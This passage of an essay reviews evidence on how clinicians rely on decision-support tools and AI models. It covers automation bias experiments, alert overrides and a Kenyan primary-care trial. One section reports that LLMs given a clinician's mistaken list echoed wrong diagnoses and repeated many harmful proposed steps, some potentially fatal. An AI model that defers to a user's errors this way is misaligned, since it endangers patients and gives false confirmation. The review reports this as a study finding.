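The second group studied doctors who knew the rule but often departed from it. Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heartbeat that makes a stroke about five times as likely. Warfarin, a blood thinner, prevents many of these strokes but can cause dangerous bleeding. From 2006, American guidelines recommended using the CHADS2 score to decide whether to prescribe warfarin. The score gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or over, and two points for a previous stroke.

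Abaluck, Agha and colleagues (2022), in *Fixing Misallocation with Guidelines*, examined the records of 113,000 patients and nearly 5,800 physicians in the US veterans' health system. They searched each physician's notes for the first mention of the score. Before that mention, physicians prescribed warfarin to about half of their patients, almost regardless of risk. Afterwards, the share of low-risk patients prescribed warfarin fell by 4.9 percentage points, and the share of high-risk patients rose by 1.6 points. Physicians still departed from the guideline in more than 40% of cases.

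To judge those departures, the team estimated how much each patient would gain from warfarin. They used data from eight randomised trials, which avoid confounding by indication, and a machine-learning method for detecting differences in a treatment's effect. The predicted reduction in stroke risk ranged from about 3 to 6 percentage points. By this measure, physicians chose whom to treat about as well as random selection would have. Giving the same number of prescriptions to the patients with the highest scores would have prevented 14% more strokes for each bleed caused. A rule that also used the team's estimates would have prevented 22% more.

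This apparently strong evidence against departing from the guideline depended on treating warfarin's added bleeding risk as the same for everyone, because the trials had not shown whether it varied between patients. When Abaluck and his co-authors later dropped this assumption, their conclusion changed.

In this invented example, a bleed is as bad as a stroke, and the figures are per 100 patients.

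| | Patients with high CHADS2 scores | Patients with low CHADS2 scores |
|---|---|---|
| Strokes that warfarin prevents | 6 | 3 |
| Bleeds without warfarin | 8 | 2 |
| Net gain if warfarin adds 5 bleeds in both groups | +1 | −2 |
| Net gain if warfarin doubles each group's bleeds | −2 | +1 |

If the groups are the same size, warfarin adds an average of five bleeds per 100 patients under either assumption, so a trial that reported only the average could not show which assumption is correct. But doctors need to know which is correct to decide whether to follow the score or do the opposite.

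Abaluck, Agha and colleagues (2025), in *Are Guidelines Worth Following?*, found that the veterans who could gain most from warfarin also tended to have a higher risk of bleeding. The veterans' average bleeding risk was 5.0%, compared with 2.7% among untreated patients in the trials. If warfarin adds bleeds in proportion to that risk, strict use of the score could do worse than treating patients at random, and more than 90% of the physicians did better than the score. None of the physicians did better than the score if the added bleeding is unrelated to how much a patient gains.

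The trials contain too little information to settle which assumption is right. Across the trials, the estimated relationship between underlying bleeding risk and added bleeds was 0.30, with a standard error of 0.42, so the true value could easily be zero. Within the trials, bleeding rose with predicted risk among treated patients but not among untreated ones. That fits the proportional assumption but only weakly supports it, because the risk prediction didn't work in untreated patients.

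The 2022 result should therefore no longer count as proof that doctors made poor exceptions. Doctors often say they withhold blood thinners because a patient is frail, and the later analysis found that they do appear to weigh the benefit against the risk of bleeding, which the score leaves out. *Trials Avoid High Risk Patients and Underestimate Drug Harms* (Abaluck, Agha and Shah, 2025) reports a similar gap for cancer drugs. Patients at high risk of serious side effects were four times less likely to join a trial than low-risk patients, but their increase in those side effects after starting treatment was 2.5 times greater. A doctor is more likely to be right to depart from a rule when the trials behind it excluded patients like the one being treated.

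An individual doctor's exceptions may still be poor ones, because physicians varied widely in how often they treated. Chan's *Are Guidelines Worth Following?* reports that ranking patients by how likely physicians in general were to treat them worked better than strict adherence to the known guidelines. This supports clinical judgement, but software would have to pool thousands of physicians' decisions to produce the ranking, which would make it a form of aggregated evidence. Nobody has yet shown that using such a ranking improves patients' health.

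### Radiologists with a second reader

Doctors who have useful information of their own must still combine it with the tool's advice. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues tested how well professional radiologists do this with chest X-rays. The radiologists read some images with no other information, some with an AI system's estimate of how likely each abnormality was, some with the patient's clinical history, and some with both.

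Radiologists' readings were more accurate when they had the patient's history, but the AI's estimates did not improve accuracy on average. Agarwal and colleagues traced the lack of improvement from the AI to two mistakes. Radiologists gave its estimates too little weight compared with their own opinion, and they treated the two as independent although both came from the same image.

Suppose a radiologist first thinks pneumonia is as likely as not. Her own reading of the image raises the odds to 2 to 1, and the AI's reading alone would have raised them to 3 to 1. If the two readings were independent, she could multiply the odds and get 6 to 1, a probability of 86%. But if both readings result from the same faint shadow, multiplying counts it twice, and the right answer may be closer to 3 to 1, or 75%.

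The team calculated that, because of these mistakes, it would be best to give most cases to either a radiologist or the AI alone, and only rarely to a radiologist assisted by AI. They added that this would change if radiologists could learn to avoid the mistakes. The best arrangement also depends on what information the AI has. This one had only the image, so the clinical history gave the radiologists an advantage, but a newer system could use the history too.

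### Language models against physicians

For LLMs, the best-known comparison is a 2024 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues. Fifty physicians worked through up to six written cases, half of them with access to GPT-4 and half with only their usual references. Sánchez gives the scores for diagnostic reasoning as 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The researchers wrote its prompts and gave it each case in full, while the physicians could use it however they liked, so part of the gap may reflect how the physicians used it. The trial is now mainly of historical interest, because GPT-4 came out in 2023 and later models are much better.

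Sánchez calls it the only randomised trial of open-ended diagnostic reasoning, but there has been at least one more. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, describe a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which physicians made better diagnoses with AI than with conventional resources, but were not clearly better than the AI alone. In 2025 Goh and colleagues found a similar pattern for decisions about managing patients' care. Physicians with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it and took longer, but did not clearly do better than GPT-4 alone.

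These results bear on the override test. If doctors' departures from the AI's answers were right more often than wrong, doctors with AI should have outscored the AI, at least when they had seen its full answer. There is little sign that they did on these written cases. The trials did not plant errors in the AI's answers, so they provide less evidence about how well doctors reject clearly wrong advice.

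In 2026 a Harvard-led team reported that OpenAI's o1-preview had matched or surpassed well-trained physicians at diagnosis, emergency triage and case management (Tanner, 2026, *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*). OpenAI had released that model in September 2024, so the comparison is weak evidence about the best systems doctors can use now. Bokov and colleagues tested newer models on 300 published cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, using 110 to match an automatic grader to physicians' ratings and the other 190 for the main comparison. GPT-5.6-Sol scored highest of eight models on every part of the assessment, including treatment and safety. No physicians answered the same cases, so the test does not measure the models' lead over doctors. A model much stronger than o1-preview would very probably have a larger lead on cases of this kind.

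### What a written case leaves out

By the time a case is written up, someone has already questioned and examined the patient, decided which findings matter and put them in order. If the patient has a "broken leg", either the text mentions it and the AI can read it too, or the text omits it and nobody can discover it. Tests that use written cases therefore can't detect the advantage clinicians most often claim, which is that they find such exceptions.

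Published cases also tend to have a known answer that graders can mark against, which many real decisions lack. Bokov and colleagues point out that when a second specialist disagrees with the first, it is not always possible to establish who was more accurate.

In 2024, Paul Hager and colleagues made the task more realistic by using records from 2,400 real hospital cases and having LLMs request examinations and tests step by step instead of receiving everything at once. Bokov and colleagues conclude from this that diagnosing accurately does not guarantee that a model will gather information well, interpret laboratory results correctly or follow treatment recommendations. The models dated from 2023, so their scores are out of date, but the difference between diagnostic accuracy and these other skills still matters when a doctor reads that an AI has beaten physicians on written cases.

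Doctors can see and question their patients, but they do not always make use of this. The emergency doctors in Mullainathan and Obermeyer's study still seem to have overlooked many patients who were in danger. Software can now ask questions too, and in the Mass General Brigham programme an AI agent takes the history before the visit. Such an agent might have learned that the woman with high blood pressure had stopped a tablet if it had asked about each drug, but it would not have seen her grip the desk as she stood up, which made her doctor ask.

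## How often do clinicians follow advice that is wrong?

The doctor who saw her patient grip the desk had a reason to question the software's advice. Many wrong recommendations come with no such clue, so catching them depends on how carefully the clinician checks. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* separates two kinds of mistake that automation bias can lead to. A clinician makes a commission error by following incorrect advice despite having information that contradicts it, as the doctor would if she noticed that her patient was unsteady and added the third blood pressure drug anyway. An omission error is a failure to act because the system gave no prompt, such as leaving two drugs that interact dangerously on the patient's list because no alert appeared.

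A clinician who accepts a wrong answer from a tool might have given the same answer alone, so accepting it doesn't prove that the tool misled them. Max Schemmer and colleagues proposed two rates that account for this by comparing the clinician's answers before and after the advice.

Adoption rate = wrong first answers changed to match correct advice ÷ all cases in which the clinician was wrong and the advice was right

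Resistance rate = right first answers kept despite wrong advice ÷ all cases in which the clinician was right and the advice was wrong

Schemmer calls the adoption rate relative AI reliance and the resistance rate relative self-reliance. A clinician who accepts all advice has an adoption rate of 100% and a resistance rate of 0%, and one who ignores all advice has the reverse. Appropriate reliance requires both rates to be high.

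### Dermatologists and a tool that cites its sources

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measured both rates with CORA, a retrieval-based tool they had built. CORA searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook, searches again if the passages look insufficient, and then answers with links to the passages it used. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology in 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each question, they chose an answer, saw CORA's answer with its cited passages, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and then kept or changed their own. The invitation did not mention that some of CORA's answers would be wrong. All the wrong answers were CORA's own, with none planted by the researchers.

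Over 736 decisions, the physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they saw CORA's answers. Thirty-seven physicians improved, eight stayed the same and one did worse. Together they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. They adopted CORA's correct answer in 110 of the 171 cases where their own was wrong, an adoption rate of 64.3%. When CORA contradicted a correct answer, they kept their own in 31 of 48 cases, a resistance rate of 64.6%, and switched to a wrong answer in the other 17. Judging by the counts, the remaining six of the 23 were cases where CORA had agreed with the physician's correct answer and the physician changed it anyway.

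Both rates depended heavily on whether the physician thought that at least one citation supported CORA's answer.

| | No citation seemed to support the answer | At least one seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice adopted | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 93 of 121 (76.9%) |
| Wrong advice resisted | 23 of 25 (92.0%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |

When a citation seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians gave up a correct one in 15 of 23 cases. With so few cases, the true rate at which physicians keep their correct answer could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 53%. Even 53% is well below the 92% who kept it when the wrong answer had no apparent support, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

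The cause is less certain, because the researchers did not assign support at random. Physicians judged the citations after seeing CORA's answer, and one who already doubted her own choice might have been more willing both to see a passage as supportive and to switch. Chanda and colleagues acknowledge this and propose an experiment that would pair right and wrong answers with passages that support them, contradict them or only match their topic. Their study also had no group that reconsidered without help, so physicians may have made some of the corrections just by taking a second look. That probably accounts for few of them, since no physician reached the right answer on any of the 44 occasions when her first answer and CORA's were both wrong, although those may also have been the hardest questions.

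Apparent support from a citation was a useful signal, but physicians gave it too much weight. In decisions where either the physician or CORA was right at first, but not both, CORA was right 84% of the time when a citation seemed to support its answer and 67% of the time when none did. Physicians changed their answers in 75% of the cases with apparent support and 25% of those without. They therefore usually kept their own answers when CORA's lacked apparent support, even though CORA was right twice as often as they were in those cases.

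Based on the published counts, CORA alone was right 87.5% of the time. Physicians who accepted every answer would have scored about five points higher than the physicians in the study, who lost 61 correct answers by rejecting good advice and 17 by following bad advice. Chanda and colleagues describe abandoning a correct answer as the more dangerous error. The wrong treatment is equally bad for a patient whether or not the doctor had first thought of the right one, but a hospital still needs to know about the mistakes that a tool introduces. CORA would probably introduce more of them in a clinic, because the researchers used only the 45.5% of questions for which its search had found enough material.

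### Errors that researchers planted

Because a good tool makes few errors, most experimenters insert errors deliberately. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi, Ali and colleagues, describes the trial of 44 physicians that Bihorac cited. All had completed 20 hours of training in what LLMs can do, how to question them and how to evaluate their output. They had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

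Physicians who received unaltered suggestions averaged 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those who received three suggestions with planted errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the three altered cases account for the whole gap, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower. The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

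These figures compare physicians who got good advice with physicians who got bad advice, since no group worked without AI. If physicians would have scored 80% on their own, nearly five points of the unadjusted gap would come from help the second group didn't get, and nearly seven from harm caused by the errors. Sánchez points out that the trial also had no untrained group. It shows that trained physicians can still be misled, but not whether training made them harder to mislead.

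An earlier experiment found a much larger gap. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate breast X-rays on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. The radiologists were shown suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI system, but the system was simulated. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

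Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of images correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly. Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists rated most images incorrectly when the suggestion was wrong. These differences exaggerate the harm from wrong advice because the comparison is with right advice rather than no advice.

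In a 2023 study, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan measured how clinicians performed with and without AI. McKnight's Senior Living reports that they randomised 457 clinicians. These hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants judged whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Each assessed two written cases without AI, three with a standard model's predictions and three with a systematically biased model's predictions.

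Clinicians' diagnostic accuracy was 73% without AI, 75.9% with the standard predictions and 61.7% with the biased ones, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. The biased model therefore lowered accuracy by about 11 points, while the standard model raised it by only about three. A hospital that introduced such a tool could lose more accuracy on a few badly served patients than it gained on the rest, depending on how many of each it treated.

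Jabbour's team also tested whether explanations would help clinicians notice the bias. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians saw predictions with image-based explanations and 231 saw predictions alone. With the biased model, those who saw explanations were right 63.9% of the time, about two percentage points more than those who saw predictions alone, a difference that could be due to chance. Two-thirds of the participants did not know that a model could be biased by patients' demographic characteristics, so many may not have known what to look for. In Michigan Medicine's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Jabbour said that developers still had much to do to make explanations that clinicians could understand.

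### Cancers that the software missed

Omission errors are harder to notice because the screen looks the same when the software misses a finding as when the patient is healthy. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, studied them by tracking the eye movements of ten readers from England's breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers assessed 60 mammograms alone, then assessed them again six weeks later with commercial software that marks suspicious areas. The researchers had chosen many images on which the software was wrong, including 14 cancers that it had missed. The readers caught a median of 71% of those cancers when working alone and 39% with the software.

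The readers handled false alarms better. In 14 cases the software had marked a harmless area, and the share of these cases that readers correctly judged normal rose from 21% without the software to 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one such image. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on it when working alone, but only two did with the software, even though it displayed three prompts.

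Hall (2026) reports in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that Taib attributes the missed cancers to less searching. The eye-tracking data fit this explanation but give it limited support. On the cancers that the software missed, readers fixed their gaze 0.44 times a second, compared with 0.47 when working alone, a fall of about 6%. Their detection rate fell by almost half. Readers may instead have become more reluctant to call any image suspicious in the second round, which would explain both the extra missed cancers and the drop in false alarms. Every reader worked without the software first, so the order of the rounds could also have contributed.

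Experience may protect readers from false alarms better than from missed findings. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, bulges in an artery, on 20 brain scans. On scans where the AI had marked a harmless feature, inexperienced readers rated the scan normal in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without it. But the mammography readers in Taib's study were also experienced, and they still missed cancers that they had caught on their own. A radiologist can inspect a marked area and dismiss it, but she has no specific area to check when the AI marks nothing.

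### Dermatologists who ignored good advice

Clinicians can also fail by trusting a tool too little. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, tested 223 dermatologists, most of them recruited through Germany's dermatology association. Each dermatologist judged 24 images of skin lesions by moving a slider between "definitely benign" and "definitely malignant". They then saw an AI system's rating on the same slider and could change their own. They knew the AI was about 80% accurate. The researchers had arranged for it to be wrong on five images.

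The dermatologists resisted wrong advice in 85.6% of cases (487 of 569) but adopted correct advice in only 10.0% (139 of 1,384). Their accuracy rose by about one percentage point, to 65%, whereas following the AI every time would have raised it to 79%. They lost 1,245 correct answers by disregarding good advice and only 82 by following bad advice.

The scoring probably makes the adoption rate look lower than it was. For a malignant lesion, the slider had to pass 60 out of 100 to count as correct, so a dermatologist who moved it from 20 to 55 was not counted as correct despite moving a long way towards the AI's position. But on average the dermatologists moved only about a tenth of the way towards that position, so they did largely ignore the AI's advice.

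They resisted wrong advice more often than CORA's users and adopted correct advice far less often. One possible reason is that CORA gave a written answer with passages to read, while the slider showed a number without reasons. The participants, questions and scoring also differed, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered. Küper and colleagues found that more experienced dermatologists relied less on the AI than less experienced ones, but both groups' accuracy improved by about the same small amount. A doctor who distrusts a tool may therefore not be good at spotting its mistakes.

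### Would any wrong advice do the same?

Laura Zwaan, Adam Rodman and Taro Shimizu argue that any wrong information can mislead a doctor, whether or not it comes from a machine. On this view, we can learn little about AI in particular from the experiments with planted errors. A 2021 experiment by Susanne Gaube and colleagues supports their argument. The researchers gave physicians the same incorrect advice but attributed it to either an AI system or a human expert. Sánchez reports that the advice reduced diagnostic accuracy by a similar amount in both cases.

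Following advice that turns out to be wrong can also be a reasonable decision. Küper's dermatologists were right about 64% of the time on their own and knew that the AI was right about 80% of the time. Unless they had a strong reason to disagree about a particular image, their best choice was to accept its answer. If they could not tell good advice from bad, doing this every time would have given them their highest possible accuracy, but also a resistance rate of zero, because they would have followed the AI on all five planted errors.

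A low resistance rate is therefore not enough to demonstrate automation bias. A researcher also has to show that clinicians checked too little, or trusted the tool more than its record justified. Taib's team came closest to measuring checking, and the changes they saw in eye movements were small. Most of the other experiments measured only the answers. In an editorial on Jabbour's study that AuntMinnieEurope quotes, Rohan Khera and colleagues say that deferring to a model may benefit patients for whom it works well and harm those for whom it doesn't.

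The objection by Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu weakens the claim that doctors are especially gullible about machines, but it doesn't make wrong advice from a machine less harmful. A faulty model can give the same wrong advice in every hospital that uses it, whereas a mistaken colleague misleads only the few doctors who ask. A colleague may hesitate or say that the case is outside her field, but LLMs often turn uncertain statements into definite ones, so a doctor may have less warning that an answer is weak.

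### From planted errors to practice

Most of the experiments included far more errors than clinicians would expect from a tool in routine use. The highest share was in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study by Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026). Fifty-nine nurses and nine physicians from a paid online panel each considered 21 cases, 11 of them with wrong recommendations. After each decision, they learned whether the recommendation was correct and gained or lost points.

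| Experiment | Participants | Share of advice that was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Chanda and colleagues | 46 physicians | about 12.5%, none planted |
| Küper and colleagues | 223 dermatologists | 5 of 24 (21%) |
| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 radiologists | 12 of 40 (30%) after ten correct suggestions |
| Taib and colleagues | 10 mammography readers | 28 of 60 (47%) |
| Qazi and colleagues | 44 physicians | 3 of 6 (50%) in one group |
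| Jabbour and colleagues | 457 clinicians | 3 of 6 (50%) from a biased model |
| Choudhury and colleagues | 68 nurses and physicians | 11 of 21 (52%) |

Choudhury's participants accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations (50%) and rejected 112 of 680 correct ones (16%). They trusted wrong recommendations about 0.8 points less than correct ones on a seven-point scale, so they seem to have sensed that something was wrong. They still accepted half of them, even though the feedback repeatedly showed that the tool was unreliable. Participants didn't give their own answers before seeing the recommendations, so the reliance rates can't be calculated. The panel company did not verify their professional licences.

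Frequent errors could distort the results in either direction. They might put participants on guard in a way that a tool with a good record would not, which would make resistance look better than it is on a ward. But they also create many more chances to go wrong. A rough formula separates these effects:

spoiled answers per 1,000 decisions = 1,000 × e × d × (1 − r)

Here e is the share of the tool's advice that is wrong, d is the share of those cases in which the clinician was right at first, and r is the resistance rate. In the CORA experiment, e was 0.125, d was 0.52 and r was 0.65, which gives about 23 spoiled answers per 1,000 decisions. If a better tool were wrong only 4% of the time and the other figures stayed the same, there would be about 7 per 1,000. Even if clinicians became so complacent that they resisted none of the better tool's errors, there would be about 21, slightly fewer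 than with CORA.

This calculation favours accurate tools, but it counts every spoiled answer equally, however much harm it does, and assumes that d stays the same. A strong model's remaining errors might be on questions that doctors also get wrong, which would make d smaller. But they might also involve facts missing from the record, such as a tablet that the patient has stopped taking. Those are the errors that a clinician is best placed to catch, so d would be larger and complacency would do more harm.

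There is little evidence about wrong advice in ordinary clinics. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which some specialists received a chatbot's assessments of their patients. The researchers trained software to tell these specialists' notes from those of colleagues without the chatbot, and the software did little better than guessing. They call this compelling evidence that the specialists had not simply adopted the chatbot's assessments. The result counts against wholesale copying, but the comparison doesn't isolate the cases in which the chatbot was wrong. If the chatbot usually agreed with what specialists would have written anyway, the notes would look alike even if the specialists had accepted everything, including an occasional error.

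### When the doctor's mistake steers the AI

CORA did not receive the physicians' answers, but a doctor who consults a chatbot often types in what she already suspects. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects the reply. They gave 61 published cases from the New England Journal of Medicine to eight LLMs, some with several reasoning settings, making 21 versions in all. Each version first suggested diagnoses and next steps from the case alone. It then received the same case with a clinician's list of diagnoses and proposed next steps, and an instruction to do its own analysis.

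When the clinician's list included the correct diagnosis, the models included it 20.4 percentage points more often on average than when working alone, though some of this gain was probably copying. When the list left out the correct diagnosis, the models included it 5.4 points less often. This drop varied widely by model, from 29.8 points for GPT-4o to almost nothing for Gemini 3 Pro. For GPT-5, it was 10.4 points with reasoning turned off and between 1.7 and 4.4 points at higher reasoning settings. Newer models may therefore be better at resisting incorrect lists, although extra reasoning made no consistent difference for Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Gemini 3 Pro.

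The misleading clinician also proposed next steps that an inexperienced doctor might plausibly suggest, and experts rated how much harm each could do. On average, the models repeated 58% of the mildly harmful suggestions and 32% of those that could cause death, so a doctor could easily get her own bad plan back in more polished wording. Lopez and colleagues tested only what the models wrote, so the study doesn't show how many doctors would have acted on it.

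A doctor who sees an AI model repeat her suspicion may treat it as an independent second opinion, as the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study did with the AI's reading of an X-ray. In a chat, the two opinions can be even less independent, because the model's answer is based partly on what the doctor wrote. If she says she suspects pneumonia and the model answers pneumonia, she has learned less than if it had given the same answer to a neutral question.

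Clinicians and LLMs may also make the same mistakes independently. *Complementary Vulnerabilities (2026)* notes that both can "anchor". A clinician fixates on a first impression, while an LLM's answer may depend too much on the content and order of the prompt. The paper warns that errors with the same name do not necessarily affect the same patients. But LLMs learn largely from text that people wrote, so they may have picked up some of the habits that mislead clinicians. The paper therefore recommends that hospitals give both the same cases and measure how far their errors overlap.

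The CORA counts allow a rough version of this test. Physicians were wrong at first in 29.2% of decisions and CORA in 12.5%. If their errors had been unrelated, both would have been wrong in about 27 of the 736 decisions, but both were wrong in 44. Some questions were harder than others, which could produce this overlap even if physicians and CORA don't reason in similar ways. A second opinion is less useful if it tends to be wrong on the same cases as the first, whatever the cause.

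*Your errors and the chatbot's errors stack up* (Seugling, 2026, JAMA Internal Medicine) argues that the reasoning errors of clinicians and chatbots add to each other instead of cancelling out. This is a risk when a doctor shares a mistaken suspicion and then treats the chatbot's agreement as confirmation. The claim is too strong as a general rule, because CORA's users made fewer errors with the tool than without it (17.4% compared with 29.2%). These physicians had given their own answers first, and CORA had not seen them. This prevented the physicians from steering the tool, but it did not protect them when both were wrong.

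## What happens when decision support is used on real patients?

In most experiments on wrong advice, clinicians had to look at the tool's answer before they could finish a case, but in a hospital they can often close a warning with one click. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, pooled studies of drug interaction alerts and found that clinicians overrode 79.8% of them. Because advice can't help patients if nobody acts on it, studies of real care have to measure neglect as well as excessive trust.

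### Warnings that clinicians dismiss

The usual explanation for high override rates is alert fatigue, in which clinicians who see too many irrelevant alerts start to dismiss the important ones too. According to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, false alarms can make overriding a habit. Epic's first sepsis model, for example, produced many false alarms.

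A high rate of overridden alerts doesn't prove that clinicians have alert fatigue. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* lists legitimate reasons for an override, such as a duplicate message, a known exception or an alert that appears at the wrong moment. In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that specified how to measure alert fatigue, and that review used the number of alerts as a stand-in. They argue that clinicians who were simply worn down would dismiss every type of alert at a similar rate. If the rates differ, clinicians are probably choosing which alerts to ignore, though they may choose badly.

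Doctors often give sensible reasons for overriding alerts. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* describes an alert about high blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease. Doctors overrode it 742 out of 1,243 times (about 60%), usually because they planned to repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. Some wrote that the patient could not tolerate the recommended drug. However, a doctor who clicks "will discuss with patient" may not have that discussion.

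Separating justified overrides from harmful ones requires reviewing the cases. *Inappropriate overriding of EHR alerts linked to 6-fold increase in adverse events*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes an intensive care study in which two reviewers judged 81.6% of 2,448 overrides appropriate. There were 16.5 actual or potential drug injuries per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. Those rates imply that the inappropriate overrides, less than a fifth of the total, accounted for more than half of these injuries.

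AHRQ PSNet's *High-priority drug-drug interaction clinical decision support overrides* (2020) reports that clinicians using a newly installed prescribing system overrode nearly 96% of more than 16,000 interaction alerts, and that reviewers considered only 45.4% of the overrides appropriate. Across the studies that O'Sullivan's team collected, the share of overrides judged inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to over 90%. An override rate of 80% could therefore reflect either good judgement or dangerous neglect, depending on the hospital. Only five of the team's 44 studies measured what happened to patients.

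Clinicians seem to pay more attention to alerts that use information about the individual patient. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examined alerts for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of certain anti-inflammatory painkillers. Clinicians overrode 882 of the 2,361 alerts (37%). They overrode 60% of the alerts for patients with a record of taking such painkillers before, and 4% (37 of 949) of those for patients without one. They may have assumed that a patient who had tolerated the drug once would tolerate it again. That is reasonable for some side effects, but such a patient could still have a stomach bleed later.

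Hospitals can also make alerts harder to ignore. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports that, at one hospital, mandatory alerts stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings stopped 54.2% and reminders stopped 1%. A hospital can therefore largely decide how often staff comply, but compliance benefits patients only if the alerts are right.

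### AI Consult in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, designed its AI Consult tool to interrupt only when it detects a serious problem. Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and often no senior colleague to ask. An officer records the patient's complaint, examination, tests, diagnosis and prescription in separate fields. Each time she moves on from a field, the software sends the record so far to an LLM, GPT-4o, with instructions based on Kenyan guidelines. A green tick means the model found no problem. A yellow bell marks advice she can open or ignore, and a red box describes a serious concern that she must acknowledge before continuing. She sees this feedback after drafting her own decision, which she can keep even if a red box appears.

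Penda chose this timing after other designs had worked less well. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) report in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* that officers had to press a button to open an earlier version and used it in only about 60% of visits. The team also tried running the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the officer had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back.

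Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested the tool in a trial at 16 Penda clinics (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026). They randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to use it and 51 to use the same record software without it. Between April and July 2025 they enrolled 9,691 patients. Research assistants who did not know which group each patient was in telephoned the patients after three and 14 days. Six family physicians, also unaware of the group, then decided which patients had treatment failure, defined as returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care at a higher level, or suffering a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or a wrong prescription.

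Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment probably reversed the direction of the result because the two groups of officers saw different proportions of their patients at each clinic. At one clinic, officers with the tool saw 1,088 patients and those without it saw 401, while at another they saw 90 and 585. If some clinics have more treatment failures than others, this imbalance distorts the overall rates, just as disease severity distorted the comparison of drugs A and B. The estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, though each was very uncertain.

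The officers' recorded decisions did improve. The physicians reviewed notes from 2,000 visits, and the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the note were about 70% higher with the tool. Several specific decisions did not clearly improve, including whether patients with fever received antibiotics correctly and whether officers diagnosed high blood pressure. Hospital admissions and deaths were rare and similar in both groups, and the researchers found no sign that the tool had harmed anyone. The median visit took 11 minutes with or without the tool.

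The physicians also reviewed 1,000 cases in which the tool had raised a red alert. They rated its advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 918 cases and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The physicians judged the officer's response unjustified in 716 cases. Even if these included all 195 cases of full compliance, the other 521 were unjustified departures from the advice, out of 805 partial or complete departures. About 4% of the advice was poor, compared with as much as half in the experiments with planted errors. Officers in these red-alert cases therefore had many more chances to cause harm by ignoring good advice than by following bad advice.

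The trial was too small to detect a modest benefit. Agweyu's team planned it to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%. They estimated that there were five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. Under similar assumptions, a trial would need more than 30,000 patients to have a good chance of detecting a fall from 2% to 1.5%. It would need more than 100,000 to detect a modest difference in deaths and hospital admissions.

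Other features of the trial may have hidden a benefit. Penda already audited its clinicians and gave them feedback, so they had less room to improve than staff in many other clinics. Officers in the two groups worked in the same buildings and could share what they had learned. The trial used GPT-4o, which is now an old model, so the results are weak evidence of what a current one could do. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical help to develop the tool but had no role in the trial.

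### Fewer errors in the notes

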